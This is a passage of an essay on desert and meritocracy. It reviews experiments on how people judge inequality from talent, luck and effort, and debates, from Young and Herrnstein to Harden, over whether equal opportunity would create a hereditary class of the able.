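The students cared about performance roughly as much as the public did, but they were much less willing to waste money to make pay more equal. A spectator who cared only about the worse-off worker would have ignored the waste, taken 4 of the winner's 6 dollars and left both workers with 2. About 23 percent of the students were meritocrats in the economists' sense, and 44 percent fitted none of the three types. Many in this last group redistributed more after a coin toss than after a contest, but still let the winner of the toss keep more than the loser.

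The preference for rewarding performance is widespread but not universal. In September 2026 Almås and Norwegian colleagues published "Fairness Across the World", a study of 65,000 people in sixty countries with 80 percent of the world's population. According to AlphaGalileo's research news release *Luck or merit?*, people on average accept inequality more readily when it comes from work than from chance. This view is found mainly in richer, more equal, more individualistic and democratic countries. In China and India most people opposed redistributing money that others had gained by luck.

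### Talent compared with luck

A worker's output in these tasks depends on both talent and effort, so spectators who reward it may mean to reward only the effort. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked about talent directly in *The talent paradox*. In their large survey of Americans, people were more willing to accept inequality caused by talent than by luck.

The belief that talent is partly our own doing can't fully explain why people object less to gains from talent than to gains from luck. Ingvild Skarpeid, one of the researchers, included a version of the study in her doctoral thesis at the Norwegian School of Economics. *Understanding Stress and Redistributive Choice* (2024), the school's summary of the thesis, explains the difference by this belief, which seems plausible because a pianist, for example, has to practise. But the researchers also measured how far people thought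 talent and luck were within a person's control, and the difference remained when they allowed for these beliefs. So we would expect even people who believed that talent was as far beyond anyone's control as a raffle to object less to gains from talent. The researchers call this the talent paradox, though it is a paradox only if control is what matters, as philosophers who use the luck argument against desert believe.

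They then ran an experiment on two ways in which talent differs from a lucky ticket. A talent is personal, and it usually brings in nothing until the person uses it. Skarpeid (2017) registered the design in advance in *Talent as luck?*. Workers would do a real task, and a lottery would determine their earnings. For some, the lottery would depend on their date of birth, which is personal but no more under their control than a ticket. For others, it would depend on a random participation number. Workers would learn the result either before the task, when they could still act on it, or afterwards. Skarpeid planned to show each of the four resulting versions to 500 American spectators, who would divide the earnings of 200 pairs of workers. One in ten spectators' decisions would take effect.

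Spectators accepted no more inequality when it came from personal luck, in this case birthdays, than when it came from random numbers. Acting on the luck seems to have mattered instead, and Bartling and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people accept inequality from talent because talent pays only if someone acts on it. According to the abstract of the 2026 version in the *European Economic Review*, which appears in NHH's *The Talent Paradox* (2026), people may see others as owning the rewards of a talent they have acted on, even if the talent itself was beyond their control.

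This explanation fits Freiman and Nichols's results well, since Beth uses her voice and the people in the abstract question do nothing. It fits less well with Mulligan's defence of talent. He thinks it matters that our genes are part of who we are, but the spectators did not care whether the luck was personal. But a birthday is a much less important part of a person than intelligence, so the experiment may have been a weak test of his idea.

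Owning what one's talent produces sounds more like entitlement than desert. A spectator who leaves Ada her 60 may think that she deserves it, or may think, as Nozick did, that it is hers whether she deserves it or not. Both spectators make the same choice, so widespread acceptance of talented people's earnings does not show that most people think those earnings are deserved. Ownership also does not show that Ada has done more than Ben to deserve her pay, since he acts on his talent too.

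If people think in terms of ownership, they should also care little about the size of the winner's lead, and that is roughly what happens. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) summarises two experiments by Bartling and others with more than 7,000 Americans. Most accepted extreme differences in pay even if the winner only slightly outperformed the runner-up. The size of the lead mattered, but much less than whether the inequality came from performance. Under Aristotle's rule, someone who completed 51 tasks against a rival's 49 would get 51 percent of the money. These results are therefore awkward for meritocrats who want shares in proportion to merit, although the public agrees with them that merit should bring higher pay.

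### Slow workers and hard tasks

*Difficult Merits* (Drucker, 2025) tested a situation closer to Ben's. Drucker had 500 Americans turn letters into numbers for fifteen minutes, for a fixed payment per task, and then decide how to divide the earnings of pairs of workers. In one experiment, she gave some people two-letter codes and others codes of three or four letters. People with the short codes completed 96 tasks on average, and people with the long ones 48. Spectators partly made up for this by raising the share of the worker with the harder task from 39 percent of the pair's money to 44 percent.

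In the other experiment everyone did the same kind of task, but some worked faster. Drucker had measured their speed beforehand and labeled them on screen as low, medium or high ability. The slower worker in a pair had earned 44 percent of the money, and on average spectators left the share at 44 percent. Only spectators who had said it was completely unfair for talent to determine income gave the slower worker more.

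So people made some allowance for a handicap the researcher had imposed, but on average none for one the workers already had. They may have suspected that slow workers weren't trying. Drucker's measure can't rule out a lack of effort, because people who worked slowly out of boredom would also have been placed in the low group.

Pogliano (2024) addressed this doubt in *Born That Way* by telling spectators about genes. The spectators divided the earnings of two workers who had done a mathematical task, read an estimate of how heritable mathematical ability is, and then divided the money again. Some saw a high estimate and others a low one, both taken from real research. The registered plan was for 340 workers and 510 spectators. Spectators who read that genes mattered more gave more to the worse performer. About 23 percent of spectators became more generous to that worker after reading the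 estimate, while most changed nothing.

If that result carries over to wages, telling people that much of Ada's advantage is innate would persuade perhaps a quarter of them to give Ben more. This suggests that the luck argument would not persuade most of the others, even if they accepted that much of her advantage is innate.

### Effort under unequal conditions

Effort also depends partly on luck, since discouraged people often try less. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) ran experiments with about 9,000 Americans to test whether ordinary people take this into account.

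In the main experiment, a lottery gave one worker in each pair 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. Some workers knew their rate when they decided how much to do, and those paid 50 cents did about three times as many tasks as those paid 10. Others knew only that they had an even chance of either rate, so both members of those pairs chose under the same conditions. Spectators knew all of this and could divide the pair's earnings as they liked. If they had allowed for the discouraging effect of a low rate, they would have given more to low-paid workers who had known their rate than to those who had not, but they did not. The study was large enough to rule out a difference as small as 0.8 percent of the total payment.

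The spectators slightly overestimated the effect of the rates, and reminding them of it just before they decided made no difference. They did respond when Andre told them what their particular low-paid worker would have done at the high rate. Without that information, they went by what they could see. Andre points out that nobody has this information in real life, so the uncertainty works against the disadvantaged.

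He estimated that 40 percent of people would reward actual effort even if they knew how hard each worker would have worked on equal terms, while 28 percent would reward that hypothetical effort instead. Another 16 percent would never redistribute, and 15 percent would always divide the money equally. The 28 percent hold a view close to that of Roemer, who wanted to compare smokers only with others from similar backgrounds.

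The same pattern appeared in stories about ordinary life. In one, a Black employee has no chance of a promotion because of discrimination and doesn't work hard to get one. Of the participants, 81 percent thought his circumstances unfair, but 96 percent thought the unequal outcome fair. In another, a person who grew up poor with few opportunities makes hardly any effort in life, and 73 percent thought the circumstances unfair while 82 percent thought the outcome fair.

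These answers are hard to defend. Trying for a promotion that a racist employer will never grant is pointless, so refusing to try shows very little about the employee. The people who gave these answers seem to have applied the rule that effort deserves reward without asking what the effort would have achieved.

### Principles or particular cases

If Freiman and Nichols found a real conflict and larger studies confirm it, Rawls's method requires us to decide which judgments to revise. One reason to trust the abstract judgments is that particular stories stir up emotion, which the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks clouds moral judgment. Details can also distract us. A reader who loves jazz may want Beth to be rich for reasons unrelated to desert.

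Adam Smith held that we feel the difference between good and bad conduct clearly only when we consider particular examples. Miller similarly connects desert with attitudes such as admiration and gratitude, which are easier to feel towards an individual such as Beth than towards "people with genetic advantages". We also have far more practice judging particular cases than general principles. A teacher decides every year who should get the prize, but may never have to say whether people can deserve rewards for things they don't control.

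Freiman and Nichols also argue from Rawls's own comparison with grammar. Many English speakers would probably agree that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to it, yet they accept the sentence "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair." Linguists trust the judgment about the sentence and drop the rule. If the comparison holds, Rawls should trust what people say about singers and jugglers more than the principle he called a fixed point. Freiman and Nichols take no side, but they suggest that philosophers may have turned against desert partly because they spend their time on principles.

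The comparison with grammar is weakest on the point that matters most here, whether a whole community can be wrong. English speakers can't all be wrong about which sentences are good English, because their usage determines it. But whole societies have been wrong about justice, and in many of them people were comfortable with particular cases of slavery while professing principles that condemned it. The answers about the Black employee are a milder example, since a rule against discrimination seems much more trustworthy than people's reaction to this case.

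Researchers could also test whether abstractness is the cause. They could ask one group whether people *in general* deserve more if they work as hard as others but do better because of inborn talent, and another group about Beth, a woman who receives a monthly cheque just for carrying a rare gene. If people approved of the first and objected to the second, the important difference would be whether someone had used a talent, and there would be no need to choose between principles and cases.

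### Whether popularity matters

If popular opinion settled what is just, keeping a lucky windfall could be fair in India and unfair in Switzerland. Rawls later said he was looking for a conception of justice suited to the traditions of modern democracies, so he could ignore some of this variation. But Norway and the United States, both democracies, differ a good deal, and none of the three main views had a majority in either country.

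The studies can correct philosophers who rely on a consensus. The claim that unearned talent can't justify higher pay is controversial, because most Americans in these experiments let the more productive worker keep more without asking where the productivity came from. Miller's opponents therefore can't claim that common sense is simply on their side. Miller can't claim this either, since people who let Beth keep her money may think she owns it, and in Andre's experiments the public rewarded effort under conditions that make it a poor measure of what anyone deserves.

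Research can also show when a judgment is unreliable. When some of Drucker's participants divided money between themselves and someone else, those with the harder task took extra to compensate, but those with the easier task gave the other person nothing extra, although both knew how unequal the tasks were. In a large American survey experiment, *Misperceiving economic success* (2025), receiving economic rewards changed people's beliefs about whether success comes from effort or luck, and these beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. Successful people preferred not to learn the true reasons for success.

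Spectators have no money at stake, so their judgments are more impartial than those of people dividing their own pay. But they are not behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, because each knows whether her own life has gone more like Ada's or Ben's. The MBA students had good reason to expect a life like Ada's, which may be why they left larger gaps than the public did, though they also differed from the public in age and training.

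## Whether equal opportunity would produce a hereditary class of the able

If talent is partly inherited and every child has the same start, able people may take the good jobs, marry one another and have able children, until, after some generations, the top jobs belong to a hereditary class. The Scottish philosopher David Ritchie argued in 1903 that equal opportunity would produce unequal conditions. The forecast of a hereditary class is equally awkward for meritocrats, whose fair contest would turn into something like the aristocracy it replaced, and for egalitarians, whose own reforms would help to bring it about.

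### Michael Young's warning

The British sociologist Michael Young made the word "meritocracy" famous with *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire written as a history book and narrated by a smug Tory in 2034. Ashenden (2026), in *What Michael Young actually said*, sums up the narrator's formula as I + E = M, or intelligence plus effort equals merit. Schools find the children who have both and train them to run the country. Everyone else has had the same chance and failed. A labourer could once tell himself that he would have done well with a proper education, but the labourer of 2034 "has no ready buttress for his self-regard". The narrator thinks the resulting discontent is harmless, but a note at the end of the book records that he died in the riots.

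Charles Spearman, who first described the general factor *g*, had predicted instead that class hatred would fade once tests put people where they deserved to be.

Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, complained that Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, had adopted the word "meritocracy" without noticing Young's warning about it. He called hiring on merit good sense, but objected when people with one kind of merit harden into a class that has no room for others. He also thought schools had taken away the working class's natural leaders. Ernest Bevin, one of the most powerful ministers in the Labour government of 1945, left school at 11 and worked as a farm boy and a drayman. A boy as able as Bevin would now go to university and join the people he might once have opposed. Young wrote of those left behind that no underclass "has ever been left as morally naked as that".

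Ashenden denies the claim, made by the economist Kenneth Arrow and others, that Young predicted a genetic elite. Ashenden is half right. The narrator does boast that the elite is becoming hereditary, but Young is mocking him. Writing in his own voice, Young said that the new class reproduces itself through its control of education, which would work even if talent were not inherited.

### Herrnstein's syllogism

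Richard Herrnstein, the Harvard psychologist, admired Young's book as a prediction and used "meritocracy" as a term of praise. In 1971 he published an article on IQ in *The Atlantic*, and The Harvard Crimson reported its central argument, which runs in outline like this:

1. Differences in mental ability are inherited.
2. Success requires those abilities.
3. Earnings and prestige depend on success.
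4. So social standing will depend to some extent on inherited differences between people.

The conclusion establishes very little, since "to some extent" could mean 2 percent or 90. But Herrnstein also forecast a society in which biology would block movement between classes, and in which unemployment might run in families as reliably as bad teeth. This forecast needed further premises. One is that heritability will rise as reformers equalise children's surroundings, as it did in the example of the improved schools. Another is that ability will have more influence on who succeeds as reformers remove legal and social barriers. A third is that if clever people increasingly marry one another, their children will differ more from everyone else's.

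One critic, Useem, told The Harvard Crimson that the predictions "in no way flow logically" from the preceding analysis, and that social mobility showed no steady trend towards a more open society. The first objection is fair if it concerns only the four lines above. The forecast does follow once the extra premises are added, so its accuracy depends on how true those premises are and how strong the effects would be.

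### *The Bell Curve* on class and human worth

Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray developed the forecast in *The Bell Curve* (1994). *The Bell Curve Explained* (Murray, 2017), which collects the book's chapter summaries, describes a "cognitive elite" that colleges identify young and that then works, lives and marries apart from other people. About one in twenty of the most intelligent tenth of Americans worked in a handful of professions such as law, medicine and engineering in 1900, and about one in four did by 1990. Employers were also paying more for intelligence than before. If nothing changed, Herrnstein and Murray expected something like a caste society, with an underclass fixed at the bottom and an elite rewriting the rules in its own favour. They feared that the elite would keep the underclass in a "custodial state", fed and housed but not free.

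Herrnstein and Murray did not say in *The Bell Curve* that clever people matter more. They called IQ "important but not a synonym for human excellence", and wrote that a score tells you little about whether you will admire or cherish the person next to you. Their last chapter called for a society with "valued places for everyone", where being a good parent, neighbour or friend gives life purpose. They thought government could make dignity available to all mostly by interfering less, with simpler rules and fewer welfare programmes.

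Other passages of the book fit badly with this. The authors predicted that people in the lowest quarter of scores would soon become a "net drag", unable to put more into the world than they took out, and they described doing so as basic to human dignity. If so, Ben's dignity depends on the price of his labour, and a machine that did his job for 20 a day would damage it. The final chapter is much better on this point, because a person can still be a good neighbour when his wages fall.

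### How much the premises support

The first premise is partly true, though the heritability of IQ is probably nearer 0.5 than the 0.8 that Herrnstein assumed.

The second premise is that success *requires* high ability. Herrnstein's evidence included a study that followed more than 1,600 high-scoring Californian schoolchildren for forty years and found that they did extraordinarily well. But a study that follows only high scorers can't show that other people fail. Strenze's correlations suggest a much looser link, and *The Bell Curve* reports that IQ usually explains less than 10 percent of the differences in the social outcomes the book covers. Brookings' *Does the Bell Curve Ring True?* used the same data as the book and found that test scores alone explained about 15 percent of the differences in hourly earnings.

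Murray accepted in a 1998 essay that IQ is not a simple explanation of income inequality, but argued that modest correlations can have large social consequences. He is right about the extremes. White Americans in the lowest 5 percent of scores were fifteen times as likely to be poor as those in the highest 5 percent. Across the whole population, though, the effect on income is small. If heritability is 0.5 and IQ accounts for 4 percent of the variance in income, inherited differences in IQ account for about 2 percent. They would account for about 9 percent of the variance in occupation and about 16 percent in education. Genes may also affect earnings through health, looks or persistence, but Herrnstein's argument was about mental ability.

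A defender of the forecast can say that it concerns a perfect meritocracy, and these figures describe an imperfect one. Suppose, then, that people's job rank matched their IQ exactly and they married only partners with the same IQ. The lowest third of workers would have an average IQ of about 84. Their children's average would be closer to 100, because parents pass on only the genetic part of their disadvantage, and no child in this society would suffer from a bad home or school.

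| Children of the lowest third | Average IQ | Share scoring above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting, heritability 0.5 | 92 | 27% |
| Perfect sorting, heritability 0.8 | 87 | 12% |

At a heritability of 0.5, more than a quarter of the children born at the bottom would surpass the average person and move up, which is too much movement for a caste. At 0.8 the result would be closer to one, and equal surroundings would raise heritability. The forecast of a hereditary class is therefore not absurd, but even under extreme assumptions, many families would change places in every generation.

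### Chomsky: pay need not follow ability

Herrnstein treated the third premise, that earnings and prestige go to the successful, as both a fact and a necessity. He thought society steers scarce intelligence into important work by paying for it. If bakers and lumberjacks got the highest pay and the most admiration, he wrote, the cleverest people would soon be baking bread and felling trees.

The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1972. In *Chomsky on IQ and Inequality*, he says that Herrnstein's argument holds only if people work only for gain, and doubts that Herrnstein himself would become a baker for more money. People also work because the work is interesting or useful, or earns them respect when done well. He adds that where wealth is very unequal, high pay measures service to people who can afford to pay, which is not the same as service to society.

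Chomsky (1978), in *Language Development, Human Intelligence, and Social Organization*, accepts that people probably differ by nature in their intellectual abilities. He says he could never have composed a Beethoven quartet but does not feel demeaned by this, because he can enjoy what others compose. He argues that such differences would disturb only someone who assumes that rights or rewards depend on ability. If pay does follow IQ, he calls that "a social malady" to be overcome, as slavery was.

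Herrnstein and Chomsky were both partly right. In the decades when pay in finance soared, many graduates of America's top universities who might once have gone into science, teaching or public service went to Wall Street. This supports Herrnstein's view that money moves clever people, but also Chomsky's doubt that it moves them to where they are most useful. Chomsky's argument is most convincing for composers and linguists and less so for people who clean drains. Even for work like cleaning drains, the premium needed to attract enough workers may be smaller than the one the market pays. Ada, for example, would do the demanding job for 50. How much standing and money go with ability depends partly on taxes, wages and custom, so a country could have an inherited elite of ability without an inherited elite of wealth.

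### Flynn's school race

James Flynn, after whom the rise in test scores is named, thought the forecast defeats itself. In *Ethics and Psychology*, Flynn (2009) imagines a boarding school where all money comes from an annual cross-country race. Everybody gets the same coaching and food beforehand. The winner has plenty, and whoever comes last starves unless classmates are charitable. Everyone would train as hard as possible, so the results would rank pupils quite accurately by their genes for distance running. Pupils who would rather play chess or edit the magazine would have to give that up.

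But the race stops being fair after one year, because the losers are now hungry. To keep it fair, the school has to feed, house and coach everyone whatever their results, leaving only pocket money at stake. If pupils can also earn a little pocket money from chess, algebra or poetry, many will stop running a hundred miles a week. The time needed for a respectable place then gets slower, so others train less too. The results now depend largely on who likes running, and no longer rank people well even by their running genes.

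Equal opportunity for children requires that their parents' failures not harm them, so the state must guarantee every home a decent income, health care and good schools. A meritocracy that allowed an underclass to form would last one generation, because the next generation of children would not start equal. But people who are secure can choose work they love over work that pays. Flynn points out that a hereditary class of the able would form only if people were greedy enough to compete as hard as they could for money and just enough to hand over large sums for other people's children, and he thinks "a people both money drunk and justice drunk is rare."

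This is a good argument against a hereditary underclass, since the support that makes the competition fair also keeps families from falling into poverty. It is less persuasive about a hereditary upper class. Well-paid lawyers and bankers have long been able to afford an easier life, and many of them still work very long hours. Some people compete because they like winning, and they will keep competing under a welfare state.

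Flynn also had evidence against the forecast, which implies that the average IQ of children whose parents were in the lowest third of occupations should have fallen as opportunities grew. In the United States that average had stayed at about 95 since 1932. If scores in that group follow the bell curve, about 37 percent of those children would score above the national average. Flynn admitted that this evidence was "cold comfort", because his opponents could say that America had never equalised children's circumstances and that the average would fall when it did.

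He doubted that it would matter much for income. The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had calculated that if IQ were the only cause of income differences, America would be the most equal country on earth. Incomes would become more unequal only if IQ mattered more while luck and other causes mattered as much as before.

### Whether the link has tightened

Evidence published since Flynn's article allows a more direct test of Herrnstein's argument. If he was right, ability should predict education and jobs better in recent generations than in older ones, and parents' class should predict children's ability better.

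*Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* (Van Hootegem, Røgeberg and colleagues, 2023) used official Norwegian records of men born over more than four decades and found that the correlation declined consistently. A likely reason is that as more people stay in education, a degree distinguishes less clearly between people with high and low cognitive test scores.

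The American record has changed less. According to *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?*, about 60 percent of the most able tenth of American school leavers went to college in the 1920s, and over 90 percent in the 1960s. This trend impressed Herrnstein and Murray. Yet the correlation between test scores and education has stayed around 0.55 since the First World War, with perhaps a slight rise since the 1970s. Both findings can be true because many less able students also started going to college.

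*Weakening of the cognition and height association from 1957 to 2018* compared four groups of British children, the oldest born in 1946 and the youngest in 2001. The link between social class and children's test scores appeared to weaken. But the groups took different tests, which might account for some of the change.

The best evidence for Herrnstein comes from Germany. *Polygenic Associations With Educational Attainment in East Versus West Germany* used a polygenic index, a score that adds up many small genetic differences associated with staying longer in education. Before reunification, the index predicted education about equally well in East and West. Afterwards it predicted education better in the East, as we would expect if open competition had replaced the communist state's control over who could study. But such an index also picks up the effects of family background. *The Sociogenomics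 of Social Stratification and General Theories of Inequality* adds that some of the genetic differences in the index may mark families that were already privileged and married among themselves, and might bring no advantage in a different society.

Family status persisted across generations long before anyone proposed a meritocracy. Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, traced 422,374 people in England with rare surnames, born between 1600 and 2022. Compulsory schooling and support for poor families did not measurably change how strongly status ran in families. Clark thinks the pattern fits genetic inheritance combined with marriage between people of similar status. If so, Herrnstein was right that genetic inheritance can sustain a hereditary elite, but wrong to attribute that elite to equal opportunity. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and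 environmental interplay* attributes up to 38 percent of the resemblance in occupational status between parents and children to genes, though the researchers think this may be an underestimate.

These studies don't show the tightening that Herrnstein predicted, except in one country that had just changed its political system. They can't show what would happen if opportunities were much more equal than they have been in any country.

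### Sandel on pride and humiliation

In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that meritocracy does its worst damage to what people believe about themselves. He argues that winners see their success as their own doing and forget how much they owe to luck and to other people, while losers hear that anyone who works hard can rise and conclude that they have only themselves to blame. Most American adults have no four-year degree, and for decades politicians told them that the answer to low wages was to get one. Sandel thinks the resulting humiliation helps explain the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016. He suggests that elite universities admit students by lottery from all the applicants who could do the work, so that those admitted would know they had been lucky.

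Young had made much the same observation, that people who got their jobs through their fathers at least knew it, whereas the new elite can "believe they have morality on their side". Hayek feared something similar if people came to think that pay measured merit.

Meritocrats answer that Sandel describes credentials, not merit. The British journalist Adrian Wooldridge, whose *The Aristocracy of Talent* is reviewed in Geiger's *Merit Exists, and So Does Inequality*, thinks that the rich have corrupted meritocracy by buying their children an expensive education, and that the cure is more meritocracy. Mulligan would agree. If a degree mainly shows that someone's parents could pay, a graduate who takes pride in it is mistaken about the facts, and abolishing inherited advantage would remove the excuse for that pride. Young opposed letting schools and their certificates decide who has merit.

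The reply is a good one for America today, but it does not help Young's labourer, who had a fair chance and still failed. A more accurate contest would leave him less able to blame the judges. Geiger, who defends merit, also doubts that anyone can separate inborn ability from learning as Wooldridge hopes. But the humiliation depends on a further belief that the contest measures a person's worth. Most people who can't sing don't feel humiliated by singers, because nobody has told them that their worth depends on singing.

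### Harden: genetic differences without ranks

The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden argues in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021) that egalitarians should stop denying that genes matter. In one sample of Americans who were in high school in the 1990s, 55 percent of those with the highest polygenic scores finished college, compared with 11 percent of those with the lowest. Harden thinks researchers who ignore such differences will misjudge which policies help children, because parents' genes may partly explain both why a home is full of books and why the child reads well. She insists that a genetic cause does not rule out a social remedy, and borrows an example from Goldberger, the economist who reexamined the foster-child study. Poor eyesight is partly genetic, but glasses correct it without changing anyone's genes.

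Nobody earns their genes, so Harden, like Rawls, concludes that the advantages genes bring should benefit people who inherited worse ones. She rejects the idea that better genes make someone a better or more deserving person, which she regards as the core of eugenics. Airlines may still choose pilots for their good eyesight, but that gives them no reason to think that short-sighted people matter less.

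Geiger finds this view of justice unrealistic and objects that a doctor's child who becomes a doctor has gone through eight years of hard training, which "is anything but luck". That is true of the training, but a less gifted student might train just as hard and fail, and Harden is concerned with the difference between those two students. As Geiger complains, Harden is less clear about how a society should rearrange itself to include everyone.

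### Fairness and worth if the forecast came true

Suppose, after several generations of equal schooling, the descendants of people like Ada held nearly all the demanding jobs and the descendants of people like Ben held hardly any. The facts about genes would not settle whether this was fair. Alan Ryan, reviewing *The Bell Curve* in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that Herrnstein's views on intelligence are compatible with almost any politics. A socialist could use them to argue for extra teaching and income for the less able, while a libertarian could attribute the differences to luck and do nothing about them.

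Mulligan would have no objection as long as each applicant had competed on equal terms. Rawls knew Young's book and thought his own principles would prevent the society it describes. Besides applying the difference principle, he wanted schools to spend money on enriching the lives of the less gifted, even where doing so would never raise production. Anderson would look at how the two groups treated each other. If they lived apart, never intermarried, and spoke of each other with contempt or deference, she would call the society unjust whatever their wages.

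Heredity by itself adds little to the complaint. Ben's great-grandson has the same grievance as Ben, that he earns less because of abilities he did not choose. That would be true even if he were the first in his family born with such abilities. The new problem is the separation between the classes, which makes it easier for the people at the top to stop thinking of the others as their equals.

They would be wrong to stop, because even if the forecast came true, it would not help to show that IQ scores are linked to moral worth. Flynn thought it "a kind of blasphemy" to object that redistribution pays some people less than they are worth, because only God could know what people are worth. The gap between the classes would not be very large either. At a heritability of 0.5, children born into the lowest third would average about 8 points below the population as a whole. Brothers and sisters,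 whose scores correlate at roughly 0.5, differ by about 12 points on average. If 8 points made one class of people matter less, there would be more reason to say that one of the children in most families matters less.
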